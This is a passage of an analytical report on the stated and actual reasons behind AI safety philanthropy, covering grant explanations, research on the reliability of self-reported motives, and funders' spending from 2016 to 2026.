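Eight of the grant texts are short Open Philanthropy pages that end by naming the focus area. Six of these contain little more than the purpose of the money and the focus area. They are *Safe AI Forum operating expenses*, *AI Standards Lab AI standards and risk management frameworks*, and the pages on the Mila research institute, Samet Oymak's research, $30,000 in prizes for a competition on the safety of language models and AI agents, and Good Ancestors, which campaigns in Australia for policies against catastrophic risks.

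The remaining two also describe how the grant came about. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Open Science* records that a $1.7 million grant came from a request for proposals to test AI agents on realistic tasks. The grant was for a benchmark of how well language models can evaluate, replicate and conduct research. Open Philanthropy called its $100,000 grant for AI Impacts a renewal of earlier support.

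The sample also includes four longer Open Philanthropy pages, on OpenAI and on the three grants to MIRI.

Three more texts are consecutive grant explanations from the Long Term Future Fund (2019). The fund's managers supported Shahar Avin because they thought well of his past work and several people they trusted had recommended him. They funded Lucius Caviola to spend two years at Harvard studying the psychology of effective altruism and concern for the long-term future, and reported that an academic they trusted had a positive impression of him. For Ought, an AI research group, they relied mostly on their reasons from the previous round, but added that they wanted to help it find a wider range of funders.

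The last seven are the fund's explanations that mention AI's progress or future, such as those for Anson Ho's study of takeoff speeds and the workshop on AI consciousness. Because they were selected for that subject, timelines and capability results should be more common in them than in the fund's other explanations.

| Sample | Texts | Timeline estimate | Capability result | General progress claim | Recipient's quality | Lack of other funding | No grant-level reason |
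|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, short pages | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Open Philanthropy, longer pages | 4 | 2 | 0 | Not coded | 4 | Not coded | 0 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, consecutive explanations | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, explanations touching on AI progress | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Not coded | Not coded | 0 |

The four documents counted as citing the recipient's quality include the 2019 page on MIRI, where staff referred back to their earlier view of MIRI's strengths and weaknesses. The sample contains no grant explanations from the FTX Future Fund or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes almost none.

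Both timeline estimates appear on longer Open Philanthropy pages. One counted in OpenAI's favour and the other against MIRI, but a tally of mentions counts them the same way.

The total for timelines also depends on not counting the sentence about the focus area as a reason. If that sentence counted as citing the timeline estimate in Open Philanthropy's case for the cause, the total would rise from 2 of 22 to 10 of 22, even though staff wrote nothing about timelines on the eight short pages that would be added.

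### When a result supports a timeline

Suppose a fund manager writes: "A new model has solved half of a set of research-level mathematics problems. AGI may therefore be less than five years away, so this laboratory needs its money now." This reason could count as a timeline estimate, because the short timeline makes the grant urgent, or as a capability result, because the manager might have expected AGI much later without the new model.

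In one text outside the grant sample, a manager cites a capability result only to support a timeline forecast. This report counts the text as both. Adding it to the sample would bring the totals to three timeline estimates and one capability result among 23 texts. Counting only the forecast would make the totals three and zero, and counting only the capability result would make them two and one.

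The choice matters more for the strategy documents, because four of them use capability results in this way.

| Rule for a result that only supports a forecast | Documents with a timeline estimate | Documents with a capability result |
|---|---|---|
| Count both | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Count only the forecast | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Count only the result | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Under the last rule, the documents cite capability results slightly more often than timelines. But that rule is hard to defend for these documents, because the forecasts also had other support. In 2016, Karnofsky based his timeline estimate on surveys and long discussions with his advisers as well as on AlphaGo and ImageNet. Leaving his estimate out of the timeline count would imply that the capability results alone had produced it.

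Counting only the forecast is more reasonable for showing what a funder thought it was acting on. It would be a misleading history of why the funder came to believe in short timelines, because it would leave out almost all the capability results.

The mention of agentic coding in Coefficient Giving's autumn 2026 strategy post counts here as a general progress claim. If it were considered specific enough to be a capability result, six of the ten documents would cite capability results instead of five.

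### How far the figures can be trusted

One reader did all the coding once, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have disagreed. The sample is small and not random. Eight of the ten strategy documents come from one organisation, and the count leaves out most of its yearly reviews. The seven Long-Term Future Fund explanations on AI progress help identify rare reasons, but can't show how common they are across the fund's grants.

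Even a random sample of 22 grant explanations would give only a rough estimate. If 13% of all grant explanations cited a capability result, about one in twenty such samples would contain none that did.

The texts also differ greatly in length. A long strategy post has much more room to mention a date or a system than a two-sentence explanation of a grant to Mila, so much of the difference between strategy documents and grant pages may come from the format. Comparing texts of similar length would be fairer, but the funders haven't published many long grant explanations.

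The count also misses grants with no public explanation, for which timing may have mattered more. A reader of the Long Term Future Fund (2023) report asked whether a funder should ever insist on publishing a grant's details when there is no safety reason to keep them secret. Open Philanthropy has principles for which grants it includes in its public database, so coding every entry might still miss some of its giving.

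### Why a frequent reason may carry little weight

Authors choose what to mention partly to suit their readers. In his 2016 post on timelines, Karnofsky discussed expert surveys and trends before his advisers' analysis because he thought many readers would expect them to be the most useful evidence. He gave them less weight than the analysis, so the order of the post doesn't reflect their importance to him.

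Counting repetitions wouldn't be much better. In the same post, Karnofsky refers to the next 20 years more than a dozen times and names AlphaGo twice by the end of his main argument. He repeats the 20-year period because it is part of the claim he is defending, so the counts don't show how much AlphaGo influenced that claim.

Timeline estimates appear in two of the twelve Open Philanthropy grant texts (17%), but the grants on those two pages received $30.5 million of the about $42.8 million covered by all twelve (71%). Nearly all of that $30.5 million is the OpenAI grant. This doesn't mean that timelines account for 71% of the spending, since staff gave several other reasons for the OpenAI grant and the estimate counted against MIRI. But the 17% figure is a poor guide to where the money went, because it gives a $30,000 prize fund the same weight as a $30 million partnership.

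Published explanations also mostly concern successful applications. A fund that expects AGI within five years might receive 100 applications, reject 40 because the work would take too long to produce results, and choose 20 of the rest based on the applicants' past work. If the 20 published explanations describe only that past work, a count would find no timeline estimates, even though the fund rejected 40 applications because of its timeline.

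Practical limits on grantmaking would also rarely appear on grant pages, because staff write pages only for the grants they make. Hiring problems held back Open Philanthropy's technical grants, and Favaloro mentioned in a forum comment that staff looking for opportunities they had missed were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. These limits may have affected the organisation's spending on technical research in those years more than any timeline estimate did.

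## How well do stated reasons reveal motives in general?

A count of how often funders mention AI timelines shows only what they chose to write. Research in psychology, sociology and business suggests that a stated reason can mislead readers about motives even when nobody is lying. The author may not know what motivated them, or may have had several reasons and given the one that readers will accept. Members of a group may also agree on a decision for different reasons.

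### People who don't know what moved them

The best-known case against trusting people's accounts of their own judgements comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked directly. (Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some people may have denied it to avoid looking silly.)

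They also described an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that is closer to grantmaking. Participants read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether participants expected to meet her. Participants rated her on four qualities and then reported how much each of these five details had influenced each rating.

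Participants had read different versions of the file, so the researchers could compare how much each detail affected their ratings with how much they said it did. The researchers also asked observers who never saw the file to guess how such details would affect their ratings. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Rating | Match between reported and actual influence | Match between participants' reports and observers' guesses |
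|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were very accurate about what had influenced their ratings of her intelligence, but very inaccurate about the other three ratings. The observers, who had read nothing, gave similar answers in every case. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by working out what could plausibly have caused it, and are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Most people know that good grades make a person seem intelligent, but fewer know that we tend to rate someone more favourably if we expect to meet them.

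This suggests that a funder's stated reason on a grant page adds little information, even if it is true, when a stranger could have guessed it from the recipient's name and field alone.

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own reasoning. They thought researchers should ask when people have such access rather than whether they have it. Nisbett and Wilson had also chosen many of their situations because they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports.

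The two sides differ less about practice than about theory. Between them, they suggest that people explain their judgements best under these conditions:

- The real influence was easy to notice and a plausible cause, and there were few other plausible causes to confuse it with.
- The person was applying explicit rules, preferably with regular feedback. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, who learn formal rules for weighing evidence, could report at least roughly how much weight they gave to different factors.
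- The person gives the explanation during the task or soon after it. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes.
- The question is about something the person knows privately, such as what they were paying attention to or trying to achieve.

A programme officer can therefore probably say whether she was looking for projects that would produce results within five years. She is less likely to know how much a friend's recommendation raised her opinion of an applicant, or whether the application looked better because she read it after three weak ones. Nisbett and Wilson thought people would be especially likely to miss the effects of order, because it seems absurd that order should matter.

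### Reasons an audience will accept

Even people who know their own reasons have to decide which ones to give. In *Situated actions and vocabularies of motive*, the sociologist C. Wright Mills (1940) treated motives as explanations that people give for their own conduct and attribute to others, rather than as inner forces that people's words reveal. Each social setting has its own stock of acceptable explanations. A banker can say that he changed jobs for the money, but a priest who moved to a richer parish would need to give a different reason.

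On this view, accepted reasons also influence what people do, because someone who expects to have to justify a decision may avoid one they couldn't defend. A reason can therefore be necessary for a grant without being what made the funder want to give it. For example, a programme officer who admires a researcher might approve a grant only after finding that the work is also neglected, and then write truthfully about its neglectedness.

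Mills's account is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show how often stated and real reasons differ. According to *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991), sociologists had mostly studied how people talk about motives and had not done the research Mills proposed on the vocabularies themselves.

The reasons considered acceptable in AI safety funding are also somewhat unusual. Long-Term Future Fund managers wrote that they relied on the opinions of people they trusted, which a government agency might be embarrassed to admit. Their readers might be less forgiving of a manager who funded a project because it was prestigious, or because turning down a friend would have been awkward. The reasons people leave out therefore depend on who they expect to read the explanation.

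Letters to shareholders are a useful comparison because researchers can set a chief executive's explanations beside the company's results. Clapham and Schwenk (1991), in *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance*, reported that earlier studies had repeatedly found managers taking credit for good outcomes. Researchers disagreed about whether managers were protecting their image or honestly expected their plans to work and so looked for outside causes only when the plans failed. Bettman and Weitz tried to separate these explanations in 1983 and got mixed results, and later studies have supported both.

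In 1984 Salancik and Meindl examined the reasons chief executives gave in 18 years of annual reports, comparing companies with stable and unstable performance. Managers of the unstable companies claimed responsibility for both successes and failures more often than managers of the stable ones, and seemed reluctant to blame poor results on events outside their control. Salancik and Meindl argued that these managers had little real control and were trying to look as though they had more.

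An admission of failure can therefore serve the person making it. Berger wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand its technical research grants. He may simply have been candid, but he also presented the delay as a problem the organisation understood and could fix, which is more reassuring than saying that nobody could have known. Candour is also an alternative to Salancik and Meindl's interpretation, since managers of unstable companies may have accepted more blame because they had made more mistakes.

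### Groups that agree on a grant but not on the reasons

Some decisions have no single motive. For example, a committee set MIRI's 2019 grant by combining its members' judgements, and each member could have had different reasons for supporting it.

Studies suggest that scientific grant reviewers often disagree about the same application. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They compared the ratings and written critiques of 43 reviewers who assessed applications from the same set of 25. The reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality in either their scores or their critiques. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

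*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. Two reviewers could find the same number of faults in a proposal and still disagree about funding it. A published list of the faults wouldn't explain the decision, because it would leave out how much each reviewer would tolerate.

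Discussion makes a panel look more united than this, as an earlier study by the same research group showed. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) divided 42 experienced reviewers into four panels and filmed their meetings. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, average agreement within a panel rose from 0.09 to 0.67 after discussion, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. One application received a final score of 20 from one panel and 50 from another, on a scale from 10 (best) to 90, though the first impressions of its assigned reviewers had been much closer.

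Some of the influences seen in the films were small. In one meeting, three reviewers had each announced a final score of 4, but all three changed it to 5 after the chair remarked that 4 was a very good score for an application with such serious problems. A written summary of the application's strengths and weaknesses would probably not mention that remark.

Agreement isn't always this poor, and the design of the 2018 study probably lowered it. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* reported that all the proposals had eventually received NIH money, some only after revision, so reviewers were comparing good applications with excellent ones. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes the same limitation in several other studies, and reports better agreement when reviewers saw the full range of applications. But a narrow range can't be the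 whole explanation, because agreement was still low in a larger experiment with 412 scientists, where half of the 48 NIH proposals had gone unfunded. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes a European Union programme whose reviewers agreed closely even before they met.

The most relevant evidence for philanthropy comes from *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), which collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, including two foundations that support health research, the Foundation Dam and the Kavli Trust. Differences between applications accounted for only 18% of the variation in individual scores at the Foundation Dam and 26% at the Kavli Trust. Averaging four or five reviews per application improved reliability, but meeting a common standard for good reliability would have required about 14 reviewers at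 the Foundation Dam and 9 at the Kavli Trust.

The Foundation Dam's reviewers were less divided than its 18% makes them look. Their scores typically differed from an application's average by about half a point on a seven-point scale, the smallest gap of the four funders. Most of its applications got similar scores, so even small disagreements could change their ranking. A funder choosing among many decent applicants may likewise give reasons that apply almost equally well to the ones it rejected.

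### From shoppers and companies to foundations

These findings apply only partly to foundations. The people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments made quick judgements about things that hardly mattered to them, such as stockings. A programme officer may spend weeks on a grant, write down her reasoning as she goes and answer a manager's questions, so she should remember more of what she considered. Coefficient Giving's criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability also resemble the explicit rules that help people report their judgements accurately.

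Staff at AI safety funders also have little chance to discover that they misunderstand how they choose grants, because they may never learn whether a grant reduced the risk from AI. A stockbroker, by contrast, finds out fairly soon whether a share went up. Explicit criteria can make explanations sound more accurate than they are. Someone who has learned that a good grant is neglected and tractable can describe any approved grant that way without remembering what persuaded her.

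The shareholder letters are probably a better guide to annual reviews and appeals for money than to grant pages, since people writing reviews and appeals also have results to explain and people to impress. Open Philanthropy had dependable support from Good Ventures, so it presumably had less need to reassure donors than a public company has to reassure investors. The Long-Term Future Fund asked the public for donations, so its position was closer to a company's. Neither funder had a figure like profit that readers could use to check its claims of success.

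The reviewer studies apply most directly to panels, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Recommenders. When one person investigates a grant and another approves it, a single explanation has less disagreement to hide. The studies still suggest that the outcome might depend partly on who the programme officer was, which that officer would have no reason to mention.

### Four tests for a document

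Historians have the same problem with memoirs, letters and official papers. They can rarely question the author, so they ask how the document came to exist and what the author stood to gain from it. Four of their tests are useful here:

- Did the author write it before or after the decision? An earlier text is usually better evidence, but someone who has already decided privately may still write one to win approval.
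- Was it public or private? A private note needs to impress fewer people. But a memo to a manager also has an audience, and its author may leave out whatever the manager would dislike.
- Does it go against the author's interest? People seldom invent facts that embarrass them. As the shareholder letters show, though, it can be hard to tell what someone's interest is.
- Is it specific enough to fail? "AI is advancing quickly" would fit almost any grant or budget, while thresholds like the FTX Future Fund's give outsiders something to check.

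A document can do well on one test and badly on another. A diary is private, but its author may have written the entry years after the event. An admission can also be stronger evidence for some claims than for others. Open Philanthropy's disclosure of personal ties on its OpenAI page is good evidence that the ties existed, but it doesn't show how much they influenced the grant.

### How much a stated reason should change a reader's mind

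A simple calculation shows why these tests matter. All the percentages in it are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI safety funders.

In a hypothetical set of 200 grants, short AI timelines motivated the funder in 100 cases and played no part in the other 100. Before reading a grant's writeup, a reader should therefore put the chance that timelines motivated it at 50%. The funder cites timelines in 90 of the first 100 cases, and also in 60 of the others because its readers expect it to. Timelines were a real motive in 90 of the 150 grants where the funder cites them, so reading the stated reason raises the probability only from 50% to 60%.

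Suppose the funder sometimes admits something that reflects badly on it, such as rushing a grant because of short timelines and skipping its usual checks. It does this in 50 of the 100 cases where timelines mattered and in 10 of the 100 where they didn't. Timelines mattered in 50 of the 60 grants with the admission, or 83%. The admission is less common than the ordinary reason but much better evidence, because a funder would rarely make it if it weren't true.

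The same method applies when the funder doesn't mention timelines. The last row of the table adds the case of a two-sentence grant page, where staff would seldom mention timelines whatever their motives.

| Illustrative statement | How often it appears when timelines mattered | How often it appears when they didn't | Probability that timelines mattered, if it appears | Probability that timelines mattered, if it doesn't |
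|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason that readers expect | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Costly admission | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| Mention on a two-sentence page | 5% | 2% | 71% | 49% |

If a funder nearly always gives the expected reason when it is true, leaving it out is more informative than including it. The omission lowers the probability that the reason is true from 50% to 20%. On a two-sentence page, like many of Open Philanthropy's, an omission hardly lowers it at all.

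A reader can also count the same evidence twice. If five people independently gave the expected reason for a decision, and each was as reliable as in the first row, the probability would rise from 50% to 88%, but it would rise only to about 60% if one person wrote the reason and four colleagues copied it into later documents. Funders' strategy posts often borrow from earlier ones, so five mentions of short timelines may provide little more evidence than one.

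The result also depends on the reader's initial estimate. A reader who began with a 20% probability that timelines had influenced the funder would reach 27% after seeing the expected reason and 56% after seeing the admission against the funder's interest. The calculation treats a motive as either present or absent, but timelines might have persuaded a funder to give $2 million instead of $1 million.

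## Do the funders' spending and later accounts match their stated reasons?

The funders did not sharply increase their spending in response to the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. By one outside count, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $80 million to AI safety in 2023 and almost exactly the same amount in 2024. The big increases came in 2025 and 2026, when several things happening at once could plausibly have caused them.

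Donors and grantmakers have since said more about why they spent as they did, including some details that were missing from the original announcements.

### What each explanation predicts

If timelines drove giving, a funder should give more after shortening its estimate of the time until advanced AI. If capability results drove it, giving should rise after striking results, whether or not anyone changed a forecast. If available money drove it, giving should follow the donors' assets and rise for other causes as well as AI. If staff capacity drove it, giving should rise after the funder hires and stall while an important post is empty.

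The dates often don't show whether a funder increased its spending because of shorter timelines or because of new results. Suppose a new model surprises a funder's staff in March, and they shorten their timelines in June and approve larger grants in December. Both explanations will fit the next year's higher total equally well.

The two explanations differ when a forecaster shortens an estimate for some other reason, or when a result persuades a funder that AI is dangerous without changing anyone's timelines. Even then, the events may be too close together for yearly totals to separate. This is true of Cotra's shorter timelines, which she published in 2022, and ChatGPT, which came out a few months later.

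### Yearly totals

The table combines the funders' own figures with an outside count from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which draws on the funders' grant databases and covers work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund (AI only) | Long-Term Future Fund (AI only) | FTX Future Fund (AI only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
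| 2016 | About $11 million | Not yet giving | Not yet giving | Not yet giving |
| 2017 | About $40 million, $30 million of it for OpenAI | Not yet giving | No figure | Not yet giving |
| 2022 | No comparable figure | No figure | No figure | About $32 million, February to August |
| 2023 | $46 million (outside count) | About $30 million | About $4.3 million | Closed |
| 2024 | $63.6 million (outside count) or $168 million (own figure) | $13.2 million | About $4 million | Closed |
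| 2025 | $351 million (own figure) | About $29 million | No figure | Closed |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected (own figure) | No figure yet | Closed in August | Closed |

The figure for 2024 depends heavily on definitions. Coefficient Giving's own figure, which includes security and fieldbuilding, is 2.6 times the outside count. It is also more than three times the outside count for 2023, but most of that apparent rise comes from switching sources.

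Large grants also distort single-year spending totals. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* explains that Open Philanthropy often commits several years' money at once. For example, its $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021 was meant to last five years, or $2.2 million a year.

Only a rough average can be calculated for the years between 2017 and 2023. The same overview puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving since 2017 at about $336 million. If that total runs to the end of 2023, giving from 2018 to 2022 came to roughly $250 million, or $50 million a year. The $46 million it gave in 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, was therefore close to that average.

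### The flat years after ChatGPT

A drop in available money is a good explanation for part of this. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and later Asana, and the share price of Facebook's parent company, Meta, fell by almost two-thirds in 2022. Then FTX collapsed, and in November 2022 Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new commitments to long-term causes while it worked out how selective to be without FTX's money. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that the collapse removed several hundred million dollars a year that people in the field had expected.

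ChatGPT came out about three weeks after the largest funder had paused. A funder impressed by ChatGPT could still have given less in 2023 than it would have without the crash.

However, Meta's shares almost tripled in 2023, and Open Philanthropy's AI giving rose by only about $18 million the next year, according to the outside count. A shortage of staff fits this better. Berger said in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior people for technical research. He gave this explanation after the fact, but at least one observer had already described its AI safety teams as short of capacity in about autumn 2023.

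The Long-Term Future Fund was more clearly short of money. In September 2023, its manager Linchuan Zhang put its funding gap at $450,000 a month. The fund had planned to give $8.4 million across all causes in 2024 but gave $5.4 million.

AI grants from Tallinn's fund fell by more than half in 2024, which is harder to explain because nobody was announcing longer timelines and AI systems were still improving. A loss of wealth doesn't seem to explain the drop either, judging by the price of ether, the cryptocurrency in which he set his giving pledge. Ether's lowest price of the year rose from roughly $1,200 in 2023 to $2,100 in 2024.

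The number of funding rounds is a more likely reason. The fund had usually held two rounds a year but held only one in 2024, and the 2023 figure also includes Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn mostly paid for. The 2024 round still exceeded the Survival and Flourishing Fund's estimate of $5–15 million for all causes.

Benjamin Todd, one of that round's Recommenders, linked the extra money to Good Ventures having stopped funding several kinds of work. He estimated that groups doing that work had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as other applicants, which made grants to them look like better value to another donor. (Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy has funded, and wrote in a personal capacity.) If he was right, one funder gave more in 2024 because another had withdrawn, which none of the four explanations predicts.

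### The rise of 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled in 2025. All four explanations predict a rise that year, because timelines had shortened, AI systems had improved, Good Ventures was richer and Peter Favaloro had taken over the technical programme.

Technical research grants more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million. If the overall figures include those grants, they account for $111 million of the $183 million increase, and everything else grew by about 60%, from $122 million to $194 million.

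Shorter timelines would be a reason to give more to both. The much faster growth of technical grants fits the arrival of a new programme head and a large call for proposals. It also fits Berger's claim that better AI systems had made technical research more productive.

More money alone should have raised giving to every cause and left AI's share about the same. By an outside count, AI safety received about 12% of everything Open Philanthropy had given. In 2025 it received up to a third of Coefficient Giving's total, but that figure uses the organisation's own, much broader definition of AI giving. If that definition was again 2.6 times as broad as the outside count's, the comparable share for 2025 would be about 13%, so these figures can't show whether AI's share grew.

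The evidence is better on what determined total spending. In 2024 Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had historically concentrated on finding enough outstanding opportunities to meet Good Ventures' spending targets. Those targets depended on the founders' wish to give away their fortune, and Berger reported that by March 2025 Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending this required. Because the founders intend to give everything away, they have to give faster as they get richer, whatever they think about AI. AI timelines could still have influenced how staff divided the money.

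Of the increases, the one expected for 2026 best fits shorter timelines, the reason staff named first, though biosecurity grants were also rising quickly.

| Change in giving | Shorter timelines | Capability results | Donors' money | Staff and opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy more than triples its AI giving, 2017 | No, the estimate was unchanged | None cited | Made it possible | Yes, the OpenAI partnership |
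| FTX Future Fund starts and stops, 2022 | No | No | Yes | Staff resigned in the collapse |
| Three funders' combined total stays flat, 2023–24 | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Coefficient Giving doubles its AI giving, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially for technical research |
| Coefficient Giving expects to nearly triple it, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, as approvals were faster but staff were still scarce |

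A "yes" means only that the explanation fits the date. The years of flat giving count against the idea that funders react to impressive AI systems within about a year. A delay of two or three years would fit, but almost any rise in giving would have a striking result in the two or three years before it.

### Good Ventures narrows its giving

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and by default would not enter new ones in the near term. The cuts came to less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. Its leaders gave their reasons as well:

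- Working on so many causes had "stretched us too thin", because each one took up the leaders' time and energy.
- They wanted to concentrate on strategies in which they felt "more bought in".
- The decision did not reflect the value of the affected grantees' work.
- Good Ventures had made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

The funders didn't list what they were cutting. Berger gave one example of a new area that Good Ventures would not fund, research on whether AI systems could matter morally. Other people said the cuts included work on wild animals, shrimp and insects. The cuts also affected the "rationality" community, which grew up around the website LessWrong and overlaps heavily with AI safety.

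Lack of time was a believable reason. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through a foundation with no staff of its own. But a commenter asked why a grant to study digital minds would take more of their time than a grant for technical AI safety.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates LessWrong, guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He thought Tuna and Moskovitz didn't consider the work valuable, and that they also disliked grants that could harm their reputations or were weird in ways that caused them other problems.

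Moskovitz replied in the same online discussion that he believed all the areas were valuable in expectation. (His comments now appear as anonymous because he deleted his account, as *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* notes, but other people's replies identify many of them.) He first agreed that Habryka's guess about reputation and other costs was basically right. He then withdrew this because he thought everyone had misunderstood him as agreeing only about public relations, when he had meant costs in general.

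He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". He worried about retribution for his political work in the United States. He and Tuna had become unpopular in San Francisco for supporting a district attorney, though they had only funded a group that backed the attorney years later, and he hadn't voted for the attorney. He concluded that the public would hold him responsible for whatever his money led to, however many people stood between him and the decision.

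He also felt personally responsible, and didn't want to discover that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. When another commenter suggested that he simply didn't want to fund things he didn't endorse, he said that was part of it but not all. He added that he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough, even though he was its main funder.

These reasons overlap more than the argument suggests. A controversial grant takes up a donor's attention because he has to defend it, which is more tiring if he doesn't believe in it. Good Ventures' announcement was therefore probably true, but it didn't explain why some small grants had become so tiring.

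Moskovitz wrote that he wouldn't explain specific decisions because people would use the information against him, and that he would "choose to be less legible instead". Good Ventures' later statements therefore probably leave out some of the reasons for its decisions.

He mentioned AI only once in his account, writing that AI safety seemed to deserve more of his and Tuna's limited attention "in this period of time". He didn't name a date or an AI system, but the remark suggests that concern about AI may have been one reason for dropping other work, including some that AI safety researchers valued.

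### The dispute over reputation

Habryka developed his account in a 2025 podcast, where he claimed that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited Open Philanthropy. According to *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), he said a project had to be obviously safe for Good Ventures' reputation, because staff didn't have enough contact with its founders to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned listeners that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

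In late 2024, after Lightcone had lost Good Ventures' money, Habryka was trying to raise about $3 million for its next year. It helped his appeal if donors believed the loss was unrelated to the quality of Lightcone's work. But he was also well placed to know, having dealt with Open Philanthropy's staff for years, and he offered to bet on what they would say in a survey about their lost freedom to make grants. Someone who appears to be Berger accepted in reply that the change would rule out a "non-trivial" part of Open Philanthropy's most valuable grants, but called "huge" a matter of judgement.

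Others thought the disagreement was moral. One commenter, who admitted knowing little of the background, argued that Moskovitz objected to racist views in the rationality community and didn't want to support them even indirectly. On this reading, people mention reputation because that objection is quicker to make than a moral one. Moskovitz's own remarks partly support this. He thought the community's habit of judging ideas separately from the people who hold them had allowed fringe opinions, and he didn't want to fuel that. Habryka saw the same habit as part of the intellectual honesty that made the community useful.

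They also disagreed about politics. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy would hardly fund anyone to the right of centre in the United States. In the discussion titled *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, someone answered "This is false" without giving evidence, and Habryka complained that nobody could do anything with such a reply. Others then offered examples:

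- Open Philanthropy had made three grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, for work on immigration.
- In 2021 it had funded a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union.
- It had supported work by a Norwegian think tank with conservative politicians, which Habryka dismissed as irrelevant to American politics.

The American Conservative Union grant shows that Open Philanthropy had not always avoided the right. But it came well before the period Habryka was complaining about, so it is weak evidence against him. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, tried to correct what he called misconceptions about its AI grants. A reader asked whether it meant anything that he hadn't mentioned Good Ventures. The question was fair, because staff can recommend a grant that the donor won't pay for.

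The most useful evidence is from October 2025, when Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds, and to considering "a wider range" of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. This implies that the range had been narrower before, as Habryka had said, but it doesn't show that there had been a complete ban or that reputation was the reason. Open Philanthropy also played down the change, because by then it was working with more donors who could fund such projects themselves.

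### Bankman-Fried's motives and his staff's reasons

The FTX Future Fund's staff published detailed reasons for caring about AI, but Sam Bankman-Fried, its most important donor, may have had quite different reasons.

On 16 November 2022, days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Vox published an exchange of messages between him and its reporter Kelsey Piper. She asked whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. He agreed that it had, then added that this wasn't all of it but was a lot of it. He also described a game in which people say the right things so that others will like them. (Piper's section of Vox had accepted a grant from his family's foundation, which it disclosed.)

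Bankman-Fried soon wrote that he had thought he was talking to a friend and hadn't meant the messages for publication. In later interviews he said he had been talking about the gestures companies make to look responsible, not about his giving.

The messages are strong evidence by the usual tests, because Bankman-Fried believed they were private and they made him look bad. But they are ambiguous, since "ethics" could have meant his charity, his claims to run an honest exchange, or both. His later explanation is possible, but he had strong reasons to offer it, because he was facing investigation and most of his remaining defenders believed in his altruism. He had also been involved in effective altruism before he founded FTX, so he can't have adopted it only to improve the company's image.

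His 2023 trial was about fraud, and the jury didn't have to decide whether he cared about AI. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm and dated him, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted that view. She was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence. If her account is right, his altruism may have been sincere and his statements about it, including the messages and his later explanation of them, still unreliable, because he would have been willing to lie whenever he thought it did more good.

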